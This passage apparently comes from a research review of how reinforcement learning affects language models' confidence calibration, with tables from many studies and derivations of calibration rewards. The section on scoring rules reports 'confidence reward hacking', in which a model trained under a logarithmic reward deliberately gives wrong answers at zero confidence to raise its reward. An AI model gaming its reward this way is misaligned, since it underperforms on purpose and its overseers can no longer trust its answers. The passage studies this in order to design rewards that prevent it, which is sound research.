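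GRPO barely changed the average AUROC, but its effect varied by task. AUROC rose by 0.023 to 0.040 on the three self-evaluation tasks, fell from 0.750 to 0.700 on AG News, and changed little on the other label tasks. DPO's lower average comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks it averaged 0.811, compared with 0.812 before training. The empty-string pairs may have contributed to the drop on GSM8K, but TriviaQA used the same kind of pair and its AUROC rose.

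*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that models trained with reinforcement learning are overconfident. Averaged over the ten confidence groups, the GRPO model was overconfident on the label tasks and GSM8K, but less so on each than the original model. On the label tasks, average confidence rose by 0.003 to 0.013 while accuracy rose by 2.0 to 5.8 percentage points. On GSM8K, average confidence stayed at 0.993 while accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

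On TriviaQA without documents, GRPO lowered average confidence from 0.72 to 0.50, although accuracy stayed at 54%. The following table shows how this happened. Each cell gives average confidence and, in brackets, accuracy.

| Confidence group | Original | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.000 (17%) | 0.119 (5%) | 0.000 (14%) | 0.000 (14%) |
| 3 | 0.234 (24%) | 0.228 (15%) | 0.000 (17%) | 0.000 (18%) |
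| 4 | 0.977 (34%) | 0.312 (23%) | 0.000 (30%) | 0.000 (27%) |
| 5 | 1.000 (45%) | 0.457 (44%) | 0.011 (44%) | 0.294 (42%) |
| 6 | 1.000 (59%) | 0.644 (64%) | 0.959 (67%) | 1.000 (62%) |
| 7 | 1.000 (74%) | 0.784 (81%) | 1.000 (79%) | 1.000 (88%) |
| 10 (highest) | 1.000 (94%) | 0.938 (98%) | 1.000 (96%) | 1.000 (88%) |

The original model's confidence jumped from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 30%. GRPO and DPO moved the jump close to 50%, the value calculated for both objectives. Many answers with a 30% to 45% chance of being right therefore went from a confidence near 1 to one near 0, which is still wrong but closer to their actual accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which fits the results on the label tasks and GSM8K. Higher accuracy can't explain the results on TriviaQA, where GRPO lowered ECE by 0.064 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points,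 and DPO lowered ECE by 0.083 even though accuracy fell.

Supervised training removed the jump. In all ten groups, confidence was within 0.09 of accuracy.

GRPO may have changed the scores so little on the label tasks partly because the original model was already so certain. In at least eight of its ten groups on each task, average confidence rounds to 1.000. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.9995, all eight sampled responses will be that label 99.6% of the time. Identical rewards give no gradient, so GRPO would seldom learn from a confident mistake, whereas supervised training can correct one directly because it supplies the right label. With a less certain starting model, GRPO might have changed confidence more, for better or worse.

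The test conditions also favoured the supervised model, which had trained on the same benchmarks and with the same kind of self-evaluation question. The results show that supervised training can calibrate a model on tasks with labelled examples, but not whether its confidence would be reliable on a new subject or with a differently worded question.

### Self-distillation and accuracy by task

Self-distillation was meant to keep the model's own way of reasoning. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%. The supplied solutions were also correct, but their style differed considerably from the model's.

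The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Original | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| AG News | 85.6 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 | 91.3 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.5 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| TriviaQA | 54.2 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

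Most of the supervised model's gain in average accuracy came from the label tasks, where it trained on the benchmarks' answers instead of its own. Accuracy on HellaSwag alone rose by 11.7 points. On trivia without documents, accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Sampling until an answer is right may be part of the cause, because it can select a lucky guess on a question the model usually gets wrong. Training on that guess then reinforces guessing more than knowledge. Xie and colleagues did not run the trivia task with the benchmark's answers as training responses, so the effect of self-distillation on accuracy there is unknown.

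They recommend a short supervised phase after reinforcement learning to restore calibration while keeping the gains in accuracy. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they applied supervised training to the released model, not to the copy they had just trained with GRPO. Supervised training on that copy would have shown whether it keeps its extra accuracy, especially on trivia, where GRPO did better than supervised training.

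### Retrieving documents when confidence is low

Xie and colleagues tested how useful the scores are in practice with their retrieval system for TriviaQA. When the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system returns the answer with the higher confidence. Gains in the table are in percentage points over the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Threshold | Questions sent to retrieval, % | Gain in accuracy |
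|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 21.5 | 7.9 |
| Original | 0.10 | 25.0 | 9.1 |
| Original | 0.70 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Original | 0.90 | 30.6 | 10.6 |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100 | 17.8 |
| Supervised | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Supervised | 0.20 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 57.6 | 18.8 |
| Supervised | 0.90 | 83.5 | 19.7 |
| Supervised | Always retrieve | 100 | 19.8 |

As the threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the share of questions sent to retrieval rose by 82 percentage points with the supervised model and by less than six with the original. At a threshold of 0.70, the supervised system retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained 95% of what retrieving for every question would add. Retrieving for the same number of questions chosen at random would have gained about 11 points instead of 19.

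The supervised model's advantage is smaller when both models retrieve equally often. At a retrieval rate close to 20%, it gained 8.3 points and the original model gained 7.9. The original model was still slightly more accurate overall, at 62.1% compared with 60.8%, because it answered more questions correctly from memory.

The original scores are also more useful than the experiment's thresholds suggest, since accuracy on TriviaQA climbs from 45% to 94% across the six groups whose confidence rounds to 1.000. An operator could rank a sample of questions by confidence and set the threshold so that the lowest 58% go to retrieval, even if that threshold were around 0.99999. However, Xie and colleagues' method uses only the 20 most probable tokens and assigns all others zero probability. If "No" is not among the 20, confidence becomes exactly 1, and such answers can't be ranked against each other.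 Supervised training makes ordinary thresholds usable without first ranking a sample.

### The training history of the released models

Xie and colleagues attribute the released models' extreme scores to reinforcement learning, which they say is the last stage of training for nearly all modern language models. They say GRPO was the last step for Qwen3, but the source they cite, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), describes a different training history for the models they tested.

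According to the technical report, GRPO was the second of four post-training stages for the largest Qwen3 models, followed by supervised fine-tuning and a broader round of reinforcement learning. The developers trained the smaller models, including the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter ones, by distillation. They first trained these models on responses written by larger Qwen3 models. They then had the smaller models generate their own responses and trained them to match a larger model's token probabilities on those responses. A model trained this way can copy the sharp distribution of a teacher that went through reinforcement learning, even though the smaller model receives no reward itself.

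The retraining experiment started from a later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Qwen's model card for a lower-precision copy gives the training stages only as "Pretraining & Post-training", so the claim that this model had been through reinforcement learning depends on Xie and colleagues' account. The position of the model's step on TriviaQA also casts doubt on the claim. The step is near 30% accuracy, but a 0/1 reward for verdicts on similar questions should have put it near 50%, as it did in Xie and colleagues' own GRPO run.

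None of the measurements come from a model known to have had no reinforcement learning, although Qwen has published one, Qwen3-4B-Base, which received only pretraining. Testing it could have shown whether the scores became extreme during post-training. The comparison would need care, because Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation can be poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. Even a clear difference would not show whether reinforcement learning, distillation or supervised fine-tuning caused it.

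Reinforcement learning is better documented for Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large instruction-tuned model and a reinforcement-learning phase that rewards, among other things, correct solutions to mathematics problems. The two Gemma models still differ greatly in average ECE, at 0.256 for the smaller and 0.159 for the larger. Much of that gap reflects the larger model's accuracy, which was almost ten points higher.

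GLM-4-9B is the main exception to the pattern. It got 12% to 18% of the answers wrong on the four label tasks, but its ECE was only 0.016 to 0.086. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was post-trained with the same pipeline as the larger GLM-4, mostly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If Xie and colleagues tested the post-trained model, reinforcement learning does not always ruin the calibration of label probabilities.

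Xie and colleagues may have tested a different version. The model card for Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat* uses "GLM-4-9B" for the pretrained model and adds "Chat" for the version aligned with human preferences, but Xie and colleagues write only "GLM-4" with 9 billion parameters. If they used the pretrained model, its good calibration on labels would fit their argument about maximum likelihood. In either case, its calibration was much worse when it judged its own answers. On TriviaQA without documents, its ECE was 0.315, the highest of any model except the smaller Gemma.

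## Calibration after reinforcement learning in other models and tasks

Xie and colleagues trained copies of one small model. Research on other models covers more kinds of confidence score, but some papers compare released models that differ in several stages of training, so a difference in calibration between those models may not come from reinforcement learning.

### Option probabilities in GPT-4

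OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, an early result that many later papers cite. Post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. According to 1Cademy's course notes, *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*, the confidence score was the probability of each answer option on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy almost perfectly, and post-training made the match worse. OpenAI also reports that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality.

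This compares the same model before and after all of post-training, so it can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. We would expect some loss of calibration if the reward favoured the more likely option, as a 0/1 reward does.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the same kind of score on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. It compares two generations of model, so it provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

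### Answer labels on decision tasks

Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence in the same models before and after GRPO, using the probability of the answer label. They started from post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of copies on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and another on 500 messages from OpenAI's content-moderation data, which the model had to label safe or unsafe. They also tested each set on data it had not been trained on. For the first set this was OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice test, and for the second it was XSTest, another set of prompts to label safe or unsafe.

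The table averages Yaldiz and colleagues' results over the three model sizes.

| Test | Accuracy before, % | Supervised | GRPO | ECE before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI moderation (trained) | 79.4 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
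| XSTest (new) | 79.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose in 11 of them, but by at most 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.7 to 14.9 points. These models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR and became slightly less so afterwards, whereas according to the abstract, RLVR produces extremely overconfident models.

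The confidence scores were still nearly useless for finding errors. After GRPO, the smallest model's ECE equalled its error rate on both moderation tests (12.2% and 20.2%), which means that practically every answer had a confidence of 1.

Supervised training gave a lower ECE than GRPO in every combination, including on the new tests. However, the supervised models gave their label immediately, whereas the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. A label tends to repeat the conclusion of the reasoning before it, so some of the gap may come from the reasoning rather than the reward. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the test set, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on fresh questions. The new tests closely resembled the training tasks, so they provide little evidence about transfer to a very different task.

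#### Confidence across 64 samples

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models before GRPO training. Depending on the model and task, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave their label a probability above 0.99. They concluded from this that reinforcement learning has no calibrated samples to reinforce.

In an appendix, they add that calibrated samples would not stay calibrated. If a correct label started with a calibrated probability of 0.7, every rewarded response would still push that probability up.

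The share of probabilities above 0.99 doesn't show how often the 64 labels for a question disagreed with each other.

To address this, Yaldiz and colleagues train the answer label with a separate cross-entropy loss. The loss moves the model towards certainty after a right answer and towards equal probabilities for all options after a wrong one. This method gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations.

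### Written confidence after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied whether RLHF makes models state higher confidence. They first compared two released models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before that training. On CommonsenseQA, the earlier versions gave a wide range of confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10, while the PPO and DPO models mostly gave scores near the top.

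They suspected that the reward models were the cause. To test this, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is better, and added a random confidence score to the end of each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They tested two ordinary reward models and a DPO model, which can also act as a reward model. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model favoured one side.

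| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response over worse, no scores added | 92 | 83 | 75 |
| High score over low, same good response | 97 | 97 | 60 |
| High score over low, same poor response | 87 | 94 | 59 |
| Poor response with high score over better one with low score | 59 | 52 | 36 |

Favouring high confidence on a good response is reasonable. The problem is in the third row, where a calibrated grader would favour the low score. For ArmoRM, adding the number reversed the usual preference for better responses.

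#### What PPO did to the written scores

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves on supervised versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts in the ordinary run did not ask for a confidence score. A second run asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the reward model also graded responses that included confidence scores. They tested every model on six data sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

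The following averages cover all 12 tests. The last column again adds accuracy and ECE to estimate average confidence.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Supervised only | 54.9 | 0.387 | 0.560 | 0.936 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO | 59.2 | 0.355 | 0.562 | 0.947 |
| Llama3-8B | PPO with confidence requests | 58.8 | 0.403 | 0.522 | 0.992 |
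| Mistral-7B | Supervised only | 58.5 | 0.369 | 0.560 | 0.954 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 59.5 | 0.369 | 0.548 | 0.964 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO with confidence requests | 59.6 | 0.373 | 0.545 | 0.969 |

Ordinary PPO raised expected calibration error in 11 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 13, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO worsened calibration. Estimated confidence rose in all 24, by up to 0.023. PPO thus seems to have made the models slightly more confident, as Leng and colleagues claim, while often improving accuracy enough to outweigh the change in confidence.

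The second run is a better test of the biased reward model, because the reward could act directly on a written score only in that run. For Llama3-8B, estimated confidence rose almost to 1 and AUROC fell close to chance. The effect on Mistral-7B was much smaller, perhaps because it had a different reward model. Leng and colleagues also repeated the second run after fine-tuning the reward models to favour low scores on poor responses. ECE was then lower in all 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that the reward models' bias contributed to the overconfidence.

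This bias can't arise in RLVR unless developers also add a reward model to grade the text. That fits the GRPO results of Fan, Gao and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B had an estimated average written confidence of about 0.91 both before and after training on mathematics. But the models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) discusses other sources of overconfidence in post-trained models. It cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. It also cites work linking RLHF to sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. Either effect could distort self-evaluation, where the conversation already contains the model's answer.

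### Written confidence in reasoning models

Models trained to write long chains of reasoning provide contrary evidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, and found that the reasoning models expressed their confidence better. Each model solved a problem, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment. The results held when they also gave the ordinary models a second step.

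The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, AUROC and the Brier score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and data set. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% correctly and the ordinary GLM-4 answered 64.0%, but GLM-Z1 still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

The count of 33 is uncertain because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on all six data sets. One set is presumably a copying error, and leaving out either model gives 27 of 30. The possible error matters more for Yoon and colleagues' argument that the benefit comes from the reasoning itself, because they use the difference between Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes, which share the same parameters, as evidence.

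#### Which parts of the reasoning help

Other experiments support that conclusion without relying on Qwen3. The researchers edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then had the model give its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 72.2 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
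| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking worsened ECE the most, although accuracy hardly changed. Without the hedging phrases, the model almost always gave a confidence of 95% or 65%. This made it overconfident but raised AUROC, because the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% were mostly wrong.

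The benefit also appeared without any training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, GLM-4's expected calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. The other two non-reasoning models also improved on every measure of calibration. Forcing the reasoning models to reason longer did not reliably improve calibration, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

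These results don't show that reinforcement learning improves calibration. The ordinary models were not the starting points for the reasoning models and had been through their own post-training. R1-Distill-Qwen learned its reasoning style by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses rather than from a reward. Reinforcement learning may still help indirectly, by producing models that consider alternatives before they answer.

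Yoon and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues measured different scores, so their seemingly opposed results do not necessarily conflict. The probability a model assigns to a label after a chain of reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion it has just written. A confidence score that the model writes out can also reflect doubts and rejected alternatives earlier in the text. A model could therefore assign its label a probability of 0.999 and state a confidence of 65% in the same response.

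The confidence scores that reasoning models write also have limits. R1-Distill-Qwen rarely gave a confidence below 55%. On the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a difficult test covering graduate subjects, the reasoning models' scores had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59.

### Agreement by meaning in base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and post-trained models, measuring agreement between answers by meaning. They tested the models on grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics from OpenMathInstruct, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five worked examples. For long answers to the factual questions, another language model extracted the short answers and judged which of them matched.

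Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. This differs from earlier findings, noted by Nakkiran and colleagues, that multiple-choice probabilities can become better calibrated as models grow.

The post-trained models that were underconfident when they reasoned about grade-school mathematics were overconfident when they reasoned about the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

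The paper's abstract says that reinforcement-learning instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration. The experiments support a weaker claim, because most of them compare a base model with a released version that went through several stages of post-training. The paper's theory predicts calibration after cross-entropy training and makes no prediction for models trained in other ways.

A more controlled comparison covers Mistral-7B after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and then after DPO. The DPO version was less well calibrated than the other two, and it was significantly miscalibrated when it answered in full sentences. This isolates the effect of DPO in one model family. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so the result may not apply to RLVR.

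Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation for why base models lose calibration when they reason. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school mathematics question alone, how often the model would give each final answer. The better this prediction worked for a model, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The prediction was harder when the model reasoned before answering. Some miscalibration in reasoning models may therefore not be caused by reward training.

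### Agents, abstention and unfamiliar tasks

Errors in confidence can accumulate when a model takes actions with tools instead of answering one question. Suppose an agent must complete ten independent steps and assigns each a 99% chance of success, but each succeeds only 95% of the time. The predicted success rate for the whole task is then about 90% and the actual rate is about 60%, so an ECE of 0.04 on single steps becomes an error of about 0.30 on the task.

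Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that overconfident mistakes by one part of such a system carry over to the next. They also cite work by Serrano and colleagues showing that frontier models can take actions that they assign very low probabilities. Standard calibration metrics miss these actions because they average over thousands of ordinary ones, and a single rare action barely changes that average even if it causes serious harm.

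Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give the same zero to "I don't know" as to a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above one half. The usual RLVR reward also gives 0 for both, so it encourages a model to guess on questions it can't answer.

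Li and colleagues' *CARE-RFT* experiments are a harder test of transfer to an unfamiliar task than OpenBookQA or XSTest, because the models were trained on mathematics and tested for calibration on TruthfulQA. Without a KL penalty, ECE rose, but accuracy fell by more than ECE rose. TruthfulQA is also an awkward test of calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect that even base models could be miscalibrated on it because of the misconceptions it targets.

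### Released frontier models

Developers of frontier models now publish little evidence on these questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None reported calibration, although all gave results on dozens of other benchmarks. The researchers meant the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

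Outside researchers can measure a released model's calibration error on a public benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning this way, because the error also depends on pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, the prompt and the model's accuracy. Harder tests leave more room for overconfidence, which can produce an ECE of up to 0.60 in a model that is right 40% of the time, but only up to 0.10 in one that is right 90% of the time. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to test the checkpoints from just before and just after it with the same prompts.

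The table brings together the main comparisons. "Estimated confidence" means accuracy plus ECE.

| Study | Model | Task | Confidence score | Comparison | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Multiple-choice exam questions | Option probability | Same model before and after all post-training | Calibration worse |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Commonsense and moderation | Answer-label probability | Same models before and after GRPO | ECE lower in 12 of 12; estimated confidence slightly higher in 11 |
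| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Seven tasks | Answer-label probability or self-evaluation | Same model before and after GRPO | ECE lower; AUROC almost unchanged |
| Leng and colleagues | Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B | Six data sets | Written | Same models before and after PPO with a learned reward model | Estimated confidence higher in 24 of 24; ECE higher in 11 |
| Fan, Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Written | Same model before and after GRPO | ECE lower; estimated confidence almost unchanged |
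| Yoon and colleagues | Four families, about 32B | Factual questions and reasoning | Written | Reasoning models against ordinary ones | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Several families, 0.5B to 72B | Mathematics and factual questions | Agreement by meaning | Base models against released post-trained versions | Often more overconfident; underconfident on some mathematics |
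| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Mathematics and factual questions | Agreement by meaning | Supervised version before and after DPO | Calibration worse |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | TruthfulQA, after training on mathematics | Agreement among samples | Same models before and after GRPO without a KL penalty | ECE higher; accuracy fell by more |

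## Training and rescaling for calibrated confidence

A reward for correct answers lets a model's written confidence scores drift and pushes its label probabilities towards 0 or 1. Developers can add a reward for accurate confidence during training, or leave the model unchanged and rescale its scores afterwards.

### One reward for correctness and confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $r=1$ for a right answer and $r=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

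$$R=r-(q-r)^2$$

A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, reporting those probabilities as confidence gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09.

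The correctness term is essential. If the reward is only the negative squared error, a model that accurately states its probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. It can reach the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When the researchers trained an already accurate model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its ECE was zero.

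RLCR gives the model a stronger incentive to answer correctly when its stated confidence is higher. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, whereas under a plain correctness reward the difference is always 1. RLCR's incentive is therefore stronger than the plain reward's when confidence is above one half and weaker when it is below, falling to a difference of only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1.

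### Which scoring rules are safe

Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score keeps $q=p$ as the best confidence, but the expected reward of an honest model becomes

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The expected reward is zero at $p=0$, falls to −0.31 at about $p=0.27$ and becomes positive only above $p=0.65$. A model whose best answer has less than a 65% chance of being correct would therefore earn more on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

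The RLCR paper tested this with a guessing task. A prompt showed up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, and the model had to predict the next draw or output −1 with zero confidence. Under the logarithmic version, the model soon output −1 for nearly every task. Under the squared error, it kept guessing, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the squared error.

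Tan and colleagues call deliberate failure of this kind confidence reward hacking, and they derive which rewards rule it out. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence and best effort are both optimal, possibly tied with other behaviour, exactly when

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q}=-\frac{g'(q)}{q}\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

Under the first condition, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. The second ensures that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one, even at zero confidence. For RLCR, both fractions equal 2 and both rewards are zero at zero confidence. If a developer multiplied the squared error by a weight $k$, $f(0)$ would be $1-k$ and $g(0)$ would still be 0, so the largest weight that meets the second condition is 1, which RLCR uses. On question-answering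 and mathematics data, Tan and colleagues found that rewards that break these conditions can be hacked on some questions, while rewards that satisfy them resist hacking.

They also connect the conditions to the exams proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. On average, answering scores higher than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. Averaging such exams over many thresholds always gives a safe reward. RLCR's reward is the average in which the threshold has density $2(1-t)$, so lenient exams count for more than strict ones.

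Safe rewards can differ in how they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 when its true chance of being right is 0.7. The hybrid reward gives $q$ for a right answer and $q+\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
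| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All three calibration rewards have the same optimum, so a perfectly trained model would state a confidence of 0.7 under each. Real models fall short of the optimum, and Tan and colleagues found that they tended to err in the direction that the reward penalises less. A developer who fears confident mistakes more than excessive caution could therefore prefer the hybrid.

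### Results with RLCR

For the main experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the researchers trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each HotpotQA training question, so some questions were much harder than others. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty. For comparison, they also trained a separate classifier of the same size to predict whether the RLVR model's answer is right.

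| Training | Accuracy, % | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy, % | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
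| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR and classifier | 72.9 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on the training tasks and greatly reduced ECE. The classifier separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR on mathematics, but it requires running a second 7-billion-parameter model. RLCR did better on new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on new tasks is still large.

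RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. Estimated average confidence, again accuracy plus ECE, rose from 0.93 to 1.00 both on HotpotQA and on the new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed. Part of that increase may come from the prompts, since the untrained model wrote its confidence in its response, while the researchers appended a sentence to the RLVR model's response to obtain a number.

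Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for such an analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its responses from 249 tokens to 113. The gain was smaller with Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 for RLCR and 0.36 for RLVR.

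A variant that began with supervised training on 500 uncertainty analyses had the lowest ECE after mathematics training, but its accuracy on new tasks was only 43.8%. It often reasoned to the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Measurements of overconfidence under GRPO

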